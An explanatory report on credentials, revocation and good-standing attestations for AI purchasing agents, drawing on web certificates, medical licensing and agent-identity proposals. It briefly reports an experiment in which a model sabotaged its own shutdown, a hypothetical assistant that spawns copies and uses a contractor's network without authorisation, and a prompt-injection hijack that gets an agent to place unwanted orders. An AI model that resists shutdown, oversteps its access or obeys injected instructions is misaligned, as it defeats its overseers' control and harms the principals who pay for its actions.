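# Revocable credentials and good-standing attestations for autonomous AI agents

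## Background: how credentials are issued, checked and revoked

A credential is a signed statement that an issuer makes about a holder and that others can verify. Diplomas, driving licences and the certificates that websites send to browsers are all credentials. Credentials let strangers do business. For example, a hospital can hire a surgeon it has never met because it trusts the body that licensed the surgeon. That body can also revoke the licence, but this protects patients only if the hospital finds out.

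AI agents now place orders and make payments for people and companies, often with sellers who don't know who runs them. These sellers would like proof of who is responsible for an agent, what it may do, and whether anyone has withdrawn approval of it. Web certificates and professional licences have provided this kind of proof for decades, and their record is the best evidence of how it fails.

### Issuer, holder and counterparty

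A credential involves three parties. The issuer grants it and can withdraw it. The holder is the person, organisation or agent that the credential is about, and presents it to others. The counterparty checks it before dealing with the holder. The *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) from W3C, the web standards body, gives the example of a university that issues degrees and a graduate who holds one. W3C calls the counterparty the "verifier", while engineers who work on web certificates usually call it the "relying party".

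| | Web certificate | Medical licence | AI agent's credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A certificate authority | A medical regulator | An agent registry or a payment network |
| Holder | A website | A doctor | An agent, with its operator behind it |
| Counterparty | A visitor's browser | A hospital, a patient, a regulator abroad | A seller, a bank, a public service |
| What the issuer vouches for | This key belongs to this domain name | This doctor may practise, with or without restrictions | No settled answer: who runs the agent, whom it acts for, what it may do |
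| How the counterparty checks | Automatically, at every new connection | By searching a public register or writing to the regulator | Automatically, where the seller's software supports it |

People do most of the checking of doctors' credentials. Most medical regulators can disclose whether a doctor has a current licence and whether conditions apply to it, but only some can disclose past disciplinary action, according to *What is a Medical Regulatory Authority*, a guide from the international association of medical regulators (IAMRA).

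Browsers check websites without any human involvement. They rely on certificate authorities, organisations they trust to vouch for websites, the largest of which is Let's Encrypt. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how an authority issues a certificate. The authority checks that an applicant meets the criteria in its published practice statement. It then publishes a certificate, signed with its own key, that links the applicant's domain name to a cryptographic key. A browser that trusts the authority will then trust the website too, so that trust depends on how carefully the authority checked the applicant. Engineers call this transitive trust: Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, so Alice trusts Carol, whom she has never met.

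### What a digital signature proves

An issuer that signs electronically has a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The issuer computes a signature from the private key and the text of a statement. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

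A digital signature that passes verification gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since, according to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards institute NIST. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, notes that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, and that the signatory cannot easily deny it later. For example, a supplier with an unpaid invoice could use the signature to prove which registry had vouched for the buyer's agent.

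W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that being able to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims" in it, and leaves the counterparty to evaluate the issuer and the claims under its own rules before relying on them. If a clerk at the issuer enters the wrong company name, the signature still verifies. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments consultant David Birch (2026) calls an agent's credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the agent's chain of authority begins with a shell company.

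The other gap is time, and it is the one that matters for revocation. A statement that an issuer signed on Monday still passes the signature check on Friday, even if it stopped being true on Wednesday, because the check depends only on the text and the keys. A web certificate is therefore evidence that the subject met the issuer's criteria at some point in the past, but, as APNIC's article stresses, a visitor to a website wants to know whether it is the right site now.

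### Expiry, revocation and suspension

Issuers have three ways to stop old statements from circulating as current ones.

Expiry is the simplest way to end a credential's validity. Every web certificate carries a start date and an expiry date, both set by the issuer at the outset. The certificate then expires without further action, and any counterparty with a working clock can enforce the date. Typical lifetimes were one or two years until Let's Encrypt began issuing 90-day certificates, and in December 2025 it announced a cut to 45 days. The technical standard also permits an expiry date that means "forever", which APNIC calls "incredibly foolhardy".

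Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. An issuer may revoke a certificate because someone stole the holder's private key, because the issuer made a mistake or suffered a break-in, or because the holder gave up the activity that the certificate covered. Revoking a web certificate does not alter it, so copies on the holder's server and elsewhere still have a valid signature and a future expiry date. The issuer records the revocation separately, in a signed list or an online status service, and a counterparty that checks only the certificate will accept it even after it has been revoked.

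Suspension is a temporary withdrawal that the issuer can lift. Medical regulators use it routinely. IAMRA's *Recommended Certificate of Good Standing* lists "suspended from the register" as an ordinary status for a doctor, alongside full registration and registration with restrictions. On the web, revocation is final. A certificate authority could in principle make a revoked certificate good again by deleting its entry from the revocation list, since the certificate itself never changed, but APNIC's article calls this a terrible idea that authorities must never attempt. To restore trust, the authority issues a new certificate with a new serial number, preferably for a new key pair.

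A credential's status is what its issuer currently reports about it, which can be good, suspended, revoked or unknown. An agent registry will probably want to be able to both suspend and revoke credentials. If it can only revoke, it will hesitate to act on a suspicion, since an agent that has started ordering odd quantities may turn out to have a harmless fault. But counterparties need to learn both when a suspension starts and when it ends.

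### Letters and certificates of good standing

When a doctor moves abroad, their old licence shows the new country's regulator that a foreign body once approved them, but not whether it still does. The old regulator usually reports this in a letter to the new one. Most regulators call the letter a certificate of good standing, and IAMRA describes it as the most common way in which medical regulators exchange information on doctors.

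Such a letter contains an attestation of good standing, which is a dated statement by a named body that it has no suspension, revocation or other listed sanction in force against the holder. The version that the UK's General Medical Council (GMC) sends includes more. According to the GMC's *Request a certificate to show your good standing with us*, it shows the doctor's registration and licence status at the time of issue, any restriction, suspension or revocation, and restrictions that are no longer active, as far as the GMC's disclosure policy provides. It is valid for three months. Since September 2020 the GMC has sent it only to other medical regulators, never to the doctor, and it refers employers to its public register. Direct delivery prevents the doctor from editing the letter or withholding an unfavourable one.

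The GMC requires a doctor applying from abroad to supply a certificate of good standing from every regulator that has registered or licensed them in the last five years, even for a country where they never worked (*Your certificate of good standing*). Each certificate must still be valid on the day the GMC approves the application, so a doctor whose application is slow may have to request a new one. ECFMG, the US body that verifies the credentials of internationally trained doctors, requires the regulator to have issued the certificate within 90 days of the doctor's application.

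The contents of the letter vary. IAMRA recommends that it at least include the doctor's identity, qualifications and registration status, the date of issue, and a statement of what the letter means. It lists past suspensions, earlier refusals to register, pending investigations and the letter's expiry date as optional. An accurate letter can therefore contain nothing negative about a doctor who is under investigation.

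Company registries issue a certificate with a similar name and a much narrower meaning. According to Companies House (2021), the UK's register of companies, businesses often need one to operate overseas, where the local registry may ask for it. The certificate can include a good-standing statement, now called a "summary statement", which confirms that the company has existed continuously since incorporation and that no action is under way to strike it off. Companies House leaves this statement out if the company is late with its accounts, has too few officers, or has not supplied required information about its ownership. The certificate costs £22 and does not cover whether the company pays its suppliers on time.

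Other registries also limit what they certify. The Isle of Man Government's *Certificates of Fact and Good Standing* describes a certificate that a company is in good standing "with this office", so it doesn't cover the company's standing with other offices. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Online Status* describes a $10 online status check that is separate from the state's official certificate. The result includes a "Status as of" date, which is the date the company entered its current status, not the date of the check. A company in good standing since 2019 would show a date in 2019.

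### What an AI agent is, and how much agents buy

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, Loosemore (2026) describes an AI agent as software that is given a job in plain English and carries it out, finding, booking, buying or appealing on someone's behalf. Credentials matter most for agents that make offers, pay and sign, often with parties that have not dealt with them before. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. The agent itself is not a legal person. Birch notes that agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own, so payment always comes from a legal entity's account.

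Loosemore pictures the agent carrying a permission from its principal that states what it may do, how much it may spend, and until when. The receiving service checks the operator's signature, checks that the permission covers this exact action and that nobody has cancelled it, and applies its own limits. Birch similarly divides a merchant's question, "who placed this order?", into three: who the agent is, who the principal behind it is, and whether that principal really gave the instruction.

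Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the fraud-prevention company's data from its own network of merchants, reports that orders by consumers' agents around Black Friday 2026 were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Agents' total spending was still tiny. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. The two reports are compatible if agents bought almost nothing in 2025. Lack of trust may be part of what holds shoppers back. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have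 used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions.

How agents place orders matters more for credentials than how many they place, because an agent that fills in a shop's ordinary web forms, as a person would, need not present a credential. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through ordinary web pages, up from 15% in early September, when the rest went through protocols built for agents. Meta's shopping agent Muse, which buys through ordinary pages, arrived between those dates and soon placed about half of all agent orders. Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to tell an agent using ordinary forms from the customer. Revocable credentials can govern only the agents that present them, unless sellers start refusing the rest.

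Business purchasing is closer to the case where credentials would help, because a supplier can require them as a condition of trade. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, from Keelvar, a company that sells such software, reports over 14,000 sourcing events a month on its platform in 2026, up from about 860 in 2023, and attributes almost all of the growth to agents. A sourcing event is only a round of bidding, however, and *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026) finds that procurement staff still choose the winning suppliers and handle expensive exceptions, while agents route low-risk purchase requests. A purchasing agent is most likely to run alone on small repeat orders.

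### A purchasing agent on a Tuesday morning

Suppose a manufacturer (the principal) hires a software firm (the operator) to run a purchasing agent, which places 20 orders an hour at $200 each with a parts supplier (the counterparty). An agent registry has approved the operator and issued a credential, which the agent presents with each order. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes nearly the same situation without the credential, in which the supplier cannot tell whether the agent is legitimate, within its limits, or an impostor.

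The orders come to $4,000 an hour, or $96,000 a day if the agent never stops. No single order is large enough for anyone at the supplier to call to check it.

The registry withdraws its approval at nine on a Tuesday morning because a thief has stolen the operator's signing key. From then on, the supplier may ship parts for orders that the manufacturer never wanted and will not pay for. The exposure window is the time from the theft until the last counterparty stops accepting the credential. If the supplier hears of the withdrawal at five in the afternoon, it will have accepted 160 more orders, worth $32,000. If it relies instead on a newly issued letter of good standing that is valid for three months, as a hospital regulator might, it could accept about 43,000 orders, worth $8.6 million, before the letter expires.

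The supplier can fail to learn of the withdrawal at any of these points:

- The credential may not cover the matter. If the registry vouched only for the operator's name and address, that credential can stay good after the operator has lost its approval to run purchasing agents.
- The supplier may ask for the status and get an old answer, one that the registry prepared on Monday night.
- The registry's status service may be down, or the supplier's software may skip the check to save time, and the orders go through anyway.
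- The registry's staff may decide to withdraw approval and then take weeks to revoke the credential. Or they may revoke the wrong operator's credential, in which case the supplier turns away a sound buyer and goes on serving the bad one.
- The operator may hold a second credential from another registry, which has not heard about Tuesday or does not care.
- The people behind the operator may register a new company on Wednesday and apply again with a clean record.
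- The agent may have passed part of its job to other agents on Monday, and those agents may still be ordering under credentials that nobody has thought to revoke.

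## What an attestation about an AI agent can vouch for

A credential can be genuine and current and still not cover what the supplier needs to know. An attestation about an AI agent can support three claims, which people often run together:

- Identity: which agent this is and who runs it.
- Authority: what the principal has allowed the agent to do, up to what limit and until when.
- Standing: that no sanction is in force against the holder, according to a named body and as of a stated time.

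An agent's identity, authority and good standing can each hold while the other two fail. Suppose a credential correctly names a purchasing agent and its operator, but the manufacturer has ended its contract with the operator and the registry has suspended the operator. Only identity holds, so the supplier can tell who is placing the orders, but no one has agreed to pay for them.

An agent's authority can be valid even when its operator is suspended and misidentified, if the principal does not care about the sanction. Suppose a manufacturer knows that the registry has suspended its agent's operator, but keeps using that operator because it is cheap. The operator hides the suspension by giving the supplier a competitor's name, so the supplier is wrong about who runs the agent. The manufacturer probably still has to pay, because it signed a mandate for orders of up to $200 until the end of December.

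A thief could copy a registry's statement that a reputable operator has no sanctions against it and attach the copy to orders from the thief's own agent. The statement about the operator's standing would still be true, but the operator would have nothing to do with the orders, and the manufacturer would never have approved them.

Most work on agent credentials deals with identity and authority. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, wants each agent to carry proof of the organisation it acts for, the authority it has received and the limits of that authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* lists the questions a service faces when an agent arrives: which agent it is, who sent it, and whether that person authorised what it is trying to do. Neither list includes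 good standing, which banks check when lending to companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a bank that is considering such a loan. The bank checks the state register to confirm that the company exists and is in good standing, finds out who manages it, and contacts those people to confirm their authority.

### Why standing is the hardest to prove

Identity rests on a registry having examined the operator's papers, and authority on the manufacturer having signed a mandate. The agent can carry a signed record of either act, and the supplier can check the signature without contacting anyone.

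Good standing means that no sanction has been imposed, so there is no event to record. The agent can only carry a signed statement that somebody looked for a sanction and found none. The signature remains valid even after the statement stops being true, and the operator, who chooses which documents the agent presents, has an incentive to keep using an old, favorable one. The supplier therefore needs a recent answer from the body that would know of a sanction, either by asking it directly or by accepting a statement that the body has newly signed and the agent presents.

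Authority has this problem to a lesser degree. The manufacturer can cancel its mandate, but nobody else can, so the supplier has only one party to ask. Sanctions can come from any registry, payment network, regulator or court, so a statement of "no sanctions" means little unless it names the bodies whose records were searched.

### What a standing attestation should contain

A usable attestation needs six fields. The entries below are for the purchasing agent's operator, a few minutes before the suspension.

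| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The operator's legal name, company number and public key | The supplier cannot tell whether the statement is about the firm behind the order |
| Issuing body | The agent registry, with its signature | Nobody answers for a false statement |
| Sanctions searched for | Suspension, revocation or restriction of approval to run purchasing agents; not pending investigations | An operator under restrictions passes as fully approved |
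| Sources searched | The registry's own records and those of two named payment networks | The supplier assumes a wider search than anyone made |
| Time of search | Tuesday, 08:55 | A new signature hides an old search |
| Expiry | Tuesday, 09:55 | The operator uses the statement for months |

The subject field needs both the company number and the key. The number identifies a legal person the supplier can sue, and the key lets the supplier check that this person's agent signed the order.

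A registry can sign a statement some time after the search it is based on. For example, it might copy a payment network's list of suspended firms at midnight and sign statements from that copy all day. A statement signed at 4 p.m. would be based on information that is 16 hours old. If a statement expires one hour after the search, the damage from it is limited to about 20 orders, or $4,000.

A trust level can easily leave out the details of the checks behind it. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending the format of web certificates to agents and giving each agent a trust level from 0 to 4. An agent reaches level 2 by passing additional checks, which "MAY include sanctions screening", and needs level 3 to make purchases. A supplier that sees a level 3 certificate therefore cannot tell whether anyone screened the owner, against which lists,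 or when. The certificate authority sets the level when it issues the certificate, and the draft's sample certificate, for a "procurement-bot", lasts a year.

Sharif also lets an organisation that wants confidentiality name a subsidiary as the agent's owner. If the sanction is against the parent company, someone who honestly searches under the subsidiary's name won't find it.

### What counts as "the agent"

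The subject of an attestation could also be the software itself. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 standards, papers and industry reports and found that people use "identity" for several things, which last for very different lengths of time.

The model is the trained artefact, and it stays the same until its developer retrains it. If two firms run the same model, its identity is the same at both, even if they use it for different jobs. The closest thing a model has to an identity document is its model card, in which the developer describes the training data and intended use. The card offers no cryptographic proof that the model in service is the one it describes.

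The software version is the model plus its configuration, which consists of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and persona. The operator can change any of these in a minute. A running instance is one copy of that software running on a particular machine. Existing systems can inspect a running process and give it a short-lived certificate, but Otsuka and colleagues warn that this authenticates "the container and not the content". The supplier can confirm that it is connected to a trusted process but can't tell what the process will do next.

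An attestation can vouch for the operator or the principal behind the software. Unlike the agent, they are legal persons who can be sanctioned, and they outlast any version of the software. Many organisations could not give a registry anything more specific. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Revoking a shared key cuts off every agent that uses it.

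### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues think the law should create a new kind of legal subject. They imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source models. Three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can work out which AI was responsible, or even how many there were.

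The article distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity links each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can deter the AI itself. The article argues for thick identity because the human may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what the agent would do. Similarly, if the law could punish only an employer for an employee's crimes, the employee would have little reason to stop.

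But deterrence works only if the penalty reaches the right party. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, the law must punish both. It is very hard to know which case applies to AI agents, because they work in swarms and across companies' models, their parts change gradually, copies appear and vanish in seconds, and nobody can read an agent's goals from its internal workings.

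The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. The owners register the A-corp under their own names. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. They give its master key to an AI manager.
3. The manager issues limited tokens to other AIs. One token might allow purchases of up to $100.
4. A seller checks the token's signature and limits against a public registry, which takes milliseconds.
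5. An order with a valid token binds the A-corp. It cannot plead that a subordinate AI misbehaved, because the law recognises no such person.

This provides thin identity directly. Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. If a manager gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI will spend the A-corp's resources on its own goals instead. Managers will therefore share control only with AIs they trust, and A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent, without anyone having to decide which AIs inside it belong together.

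The argument for thin identity is stronger. Thin identity needs only named owners, a register and digital signatures, all of which companies and websites already use, and it gives the supplier someone to sue. It is less certain how much the supplier could recover, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they put in. For example, an A-corp with $500 in the bank could order $4,000 of parts in an hour. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already pursue the owners of companies with too little capital, and that sellers can refuse to deal with such companies.

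The argument for thick identity depends on a prediction that AIs, in an economy that does not exist yet, will come to treat the A-corp's survival as their own, or at least as something they need. What a model treats as itself can depend on wording. In a 2025 experiment that the article cites, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". According to the article, the A-corp works even if a model does not care about its copies, as long as they all depend on the same pool of assets. That dependence would not constrain an AI with another source of money or computing power.

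Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough operators to adopt A-corps voluntarily. Some sellers would rather not check agents, since a seller who never asked can claim not to have known. Arbel and colleagues want the law to make agents register and businesses verify them.

The registry would record each A-corp's existence, owners, keys and, if the law provides for it, the limits on each agent's authority. This list omits sanctions, although the bank in the article's analogy checks for good standing. Sanctions would be easy to add, and an A-corp would be convenient to keep such a record on because it persists when its AIs change. But a clean record earned by earlier AIs would then pass to their replacements, just as a company keeps its reputation for a while under new managers.

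### Four hard cases

The table shows what happens to an attestation about each possible subject. "Holds" means that the statement remains true, but the order may still be unsafe to accept.

| Subject | The operator updates the model overnight | The operator changes the prompt or tools | The operator runs 1,000 copies | Malicious text hijacks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Lapses | Holds, but misses the change | Holds for every copy, including other operators' | Holds, but misses the hijack |
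| Software version | Lapses | Lapses | Holds for identical copies | Holds, but misses the hijack |
| Running instance | Lapses if the copy restarts | May hold, but misses the change | Each copy needs its own | Holds, but the registry can suspend this copy alone |
| Operator | Holds | Holds | Holds for all copies | Holds, and the operator can stop the agent |
| Principal | Holds | Holds | Holds for all copies | Holds, but the principal may dispute the order |

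If an agent's model is updated overnight, an attestation about the old model describes software the agent no longer runs. A safety test result should lapse at that point, and somebody should repeat the test on the new model. But the model would be a poor basis for standing, because updating it doesn't change the operator's suspension or good record. The supplier may also fail to notice the update. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, before granting a credential, an issuer confirm which model an agent uses by sending it a prompt and looking for a hidden statistical watermark in the reply. An operator could still swap models the next day and keep using the credential.

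Changing an agent's prompt can matter more than changing its model. If the operator replaces "buy only from the approved list" with "buy the cheapest", the agent will behave differently even though its weights are the same. An attestation that includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt and tools would no longer match the agent after an edit to either, so the operator would need a new attestation each time. That is a lot of work for a $200 order, but it might be reasonable for an agent that approves loans.

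If one operator runs 1,000 copies of the purchasing agent, together they spend $4 million an hour. An attestation about the operator covers every copy, so suspending the attestation because one copy is faulty would also stop the 999 sound ones. Separate credentials allow the registry to stop only the faulty copy. Xu and colleagues estimate that registering an agent's identifier on a public blockchain costs 88 cents and takes about 15 seconds. At that rate, registering 1,000 copies one after another would cost $880 and take a little over four hours. An operator could do this for copies that run for months, but not for copies that exist for a minute.

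Hijacking is the worst case for all of these attestations. Suppose a web page that the purchasing agent reads contains a hidden instruction to order valves the manufacturer does not need, an attack called prompt injection. Every attestation in the table is still true, because the agent is the same software on the same machine, its operator is under no sanction, and its mandate is real.

Xu and colleagues add two live tests to their credentials, but neither reliably detects a hijacked agent. In the first, the agent must summarise a text, look up the date and run a calculation. This shows that the agent is online and its tools work, but a hijacked agent could also pass. In the second, the two parties compare fingerprints of their shared conversation, but that conversation would not include a malicious web page the agent had read elsewhere. The whole procedure takes about 13.5 seconds, which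 is acceptable for an agent that orders once every three minutes.

Limits that the agent cannot change are more useful. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) puts the spending rules in a separate program, which is the only one that can sign payments. It checks each request against eight rules, including a limit per transaction, a list of approved recipients and an overall budget. The owner must sign any change to the rules, so a hijacked agent can ask for a higher limit but cannot grant itself one. Wang acknowledges that the protection disappears if the agent can reach the signing function directly. None of the eight rules covers what the agent is buying, so $200 orders for useless valves from an approved supplier would go through until the budget ran out. Under the A-corp rules, the buyer would bear that loss because every order carried a valid token.

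The operator is therefore the best subject for an attestation of standing. It can be sanctioned, it can change or stop the agent, and statements about it stay true in all four cases. But the supplier also needs a credential linking this particular agent to the operator, and a mandate showing who will pay. An attestation about the model is also useful if an organization takes responsibility for recalling faulty models, but it should be separate because many innocent operators may use the same model.

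### What current proposals cover

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no single standard covers an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement. Identity checks work best, while permission checks work in simple cases but fail when agents delegate to other agents. The main proposals have the same strengths.

GLEIF's verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI, is a credential with which a company proves electronically which legal entity it is. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper and not an official position, would add "Agent Mandate Credentials", with which an agent could prove its identity, its delegated authority and its links to organisations. These credentials would not vouch for the agent's good standing. According to the paper, agents may work in groups and for short periods, so those responsible for them would issue and revoke credentials frequently, sometimes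 "on the fly". A counterparty can detect a revoked vLEI credential automatically by checking the current state of the keys behind it, according to GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025). A tool called Agent-Anchor already ties a company's credentials to an automated agent, but GLEIF describes it as a prototype.

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, is an open protocol that the identity company Vouched donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) in March 2026. The DIF's *Protocol Schemas* define its purpose as showing who an agent is and what authority it holds. That purpose does not include showing whether the agent is in good standing at any of the protocol's three compliance levels. The principal grants authority through a signed credential, and a status list shows whether that grant has been revoked or suspended. According to the DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance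 Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), support for revocation starts at the second level, so a supplier that accepts first-level agents may have no revocation status to check.

In AgentDID, Xu and colleagues include credentials for regulatory compliance and audit records as well as for an agent's origin and abilities. A qualified issuer could use one of these credentials to certify that it had found no sanctions. But the counterparty checks only the signatures, issuer, subject and expiry date, not whether the issuer has since revoked the credential. An agent that lost its approval would therefore keep passing until the credential expired.

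Sharif's draft certificate profile has the most detailed rules on revocation. It requires the counterparty to check a certificate's status and recommends that authorities publish a revocation within 60 seconds. The authority must confirm that the request came from a platform acting for the named owner, but it doesn't have to check that the listed capabilities are correct. A certificate that lists "purchase" therefore shows that the platform asked for this capability, not that the manufacturer agreed to it. The profile is one author's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and the draft expires in January 2027.

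Agent Cards provide the least assurance. Agents use them to advertise their abilities under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Otsuka and colleagues find that a signature can show that a card hasn't been altered, but A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. A card's claims can also be false when it is issued. Xu and colleagues cite a security firm's analysis in which a malicious agent exaggerated its abilities on its card and won all the tasks, without faking its identity.

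| Proposal | What it attests | Who issues it | How the counterparty learns its status | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLEI with agent mandates (GLEIF) | The organisation behind the agent and the authority it delegated | An approved issuer for the company; the company for its agent | Checks the state of the keys | Not covered |
| KYA-OS | The agent's identity and delegated authority | The party that delegates the authority | Reads a status list, at the higher levels | Not covered |
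| AgentDID (Xu and colleagues) | Origin, model, tools, test results and compliance | Issuers that the counterparty trusts | No revocation check; live tests of the agent | Possible at issue, with no later update |
| Draft X.509 profile (Sharif) | Owner, platform, capabilities and trust level | A certificate authority | Queries the authority or reads its revocation list | Optional screening before issue |
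| Agent Card | The abilities that the agent advertises | The agent's operator | Depends on other protocols | Not covered |

If the supplier learns that the operator's certificate is good, it knows only that one authority has not revoked it, not whether the operator is in good standing. The result would also be evidence of standing if the authority had promised to revoke the certificate whenever it, or another named body, sanctioned the operator. Sharif sets a target for how fast an authority should publish a revocation but no rule on when it must revoke. An agent registry could fill this gap by publishing which sanctions lead to revocation and which bodies' sanctions it follows. Any of the signed formats could carry the six fields, but some organisation would have to search the records and accept responsibility for the answer.

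## Stale status: how old the answer may be

A standing attestation with a search time of 08:55 shows the operator's standing at 08:55. If the registry suspends the operator at 09:00, a supplier that reads the attestation at 09:40 will still accept the next order. Browsers, employers and police forces have relied on status information that was days or months old, and faster software would have fixed only some of the delays that made it stale.

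### Four delays that add up

The exposure window is the sum of four delays:

*exposure window = detection + decision + publication + caching*

- Detection runs from the event that should end trust in the holder, such as a theft, until someone notices it and reports it to the issuer.
- Decision lasts until the issuer resolves to withdraw the credential, which some issuers put off even when they know they should act.
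- Publication lasts until the issuer releases a status that reflects the decision.
- Caching lasts until the last stored copy of the old status runs out, including any copies held by parties that deal with the agent's sub-agents.

Suppose the thief copied the operator's signing key at three on Monday morning. The operator notices and reports the theft 24 hours later, and the registry takes six hours to decide, so it reaches its decision at nine on Tuesday morning. It then publishes the withdrawal within seconds. If the supplier relies on a revocation list that stays valid for nine days, it may keep using the old list for up to 216 hours and accept 4,320 more orders, worth $864,000. If it keeps a status for only five minutes, it will accept one or two more orders, worth about $333 on average.

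Only the publication and caching delays depend on the protocol. In this example, the whole exposure window costs up to $984,000 with the nine-day list and about $120,000 with the five-minute cache. That $120,000 comes from the 30 hours before the registry decided, and no status protocol can reduce it.

The 216-hour figure is a worst case, in which the supplier fetched a new list just before the withdrawal. If withdrawals come at random moments, a supplier's copy has half its life left on average, or 108 hours. But the window lasts until the last counterparty stops, so it approaches the worst case as an agent deals with more suppliers. With nine suppliers that fetch their lists at unrelated times, the longest-lasting copy has nine tenths of its life left on average, or about 194 hours.

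### Revocation lists

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file containing the serial numbers of the unexpired certificates that an authority has revoked. It also gives the date of the list and the date by which the next one will appear. To check a website's certificate, a browser would:

1. Find the address of the list in the certificate.
2. Download the list and verify the authority's signature on it.
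3. Check that the date for the next list has not passed.
4. Look for the certificate's serial number.

If the number is missing, the authority had not revoked the certificate when it made the list.

The nine-day figure comes from an APNIC article, which shows a Let's Encrypt list dated 22 April 2026 with the next one due on 1 May. The article also shows the start of a newer list, dated 23 April. Let's Encrypt had therefore replaced the list within about 27 hours, although a client could keep using the old one for nine days. Without any change by the issuer, a supplier that downloaded the list every day would be exposed for at most about 51 hours (27 for publication and 24 for caching), and its worst loss would fall from $864,000 to about $204,000.

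The volume of data kept browsers from doing this. Certificate authorities publish about 3,000 active lists totaling 300 MB, according to *CRLite*, an August 2025 article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Serving the lists is also expensive. In 2014 a bug called Heartbleed exposed many websites' private keys, and authorities revoked certificates in bulk. Schanck's *Clubcards for the WebPKI* cites an estimate that the revocations added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

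An agent registry would probably not have this problem for years. A list of 500 revoked operators, at about 40 bytes an entry, would take up 20 kB.

### Asking the issuer

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check one certificate instead of downloading a list of revoked ones. The browser sends the certificate's serial number, and the authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". As APNIC points out, "good" means only that the authority has not revoked a certificate with that number, not that it ever issued one.

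An online answer can also be old. Authorities usually take the answer from their latest revocation list, can sign it in advance, and let clients store it. APNIC's sample answer, from March 2022, was valid for seven days. A supplier that had stored such a "good" answer could accept $672,000 of orders after the revocation. An authority could sign answers that last five minutes, but would then have to sign many more.

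At its peak in early 2025, Let's Encrypt's certificate-status service received about 340 billion queries a month, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). A content delivery network handled more than 140,000 queries a second for Let's Encrypt, while Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000, so roughly nine in ten queries got a stored answer.

Another complaint was that revocation checks were slow. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, reported in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) that the median check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean nearly a second. By 2025, Mozilla had measured a median of 100 milliseconds. A supplier that receives an order every three minutes would not notice that delay, although someone loading a web page would.

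The load would be manageable as well. If a million purchasing agents each placed 20 orders an hour and every order caused one query, the registry would receive about 5,600 queries a second, or 4% of Let's Encrypt's peak. Two of the web's reasons for giving up on online queries therefore apply only weakly to an agent registry, though privacy is a better reason to avoid them.

### What a status query gives away

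When a browser asks an authority about a certificate, the authority learns which website someone at the browser's internet address is visiting. Browsers usually sent the query unencrypted, so anyone who could observe the connection could learn this too. Aas gives this loss of privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt ended its service. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep the data, but it could have kept some by accident, or a court could have ordered it to collect the data.

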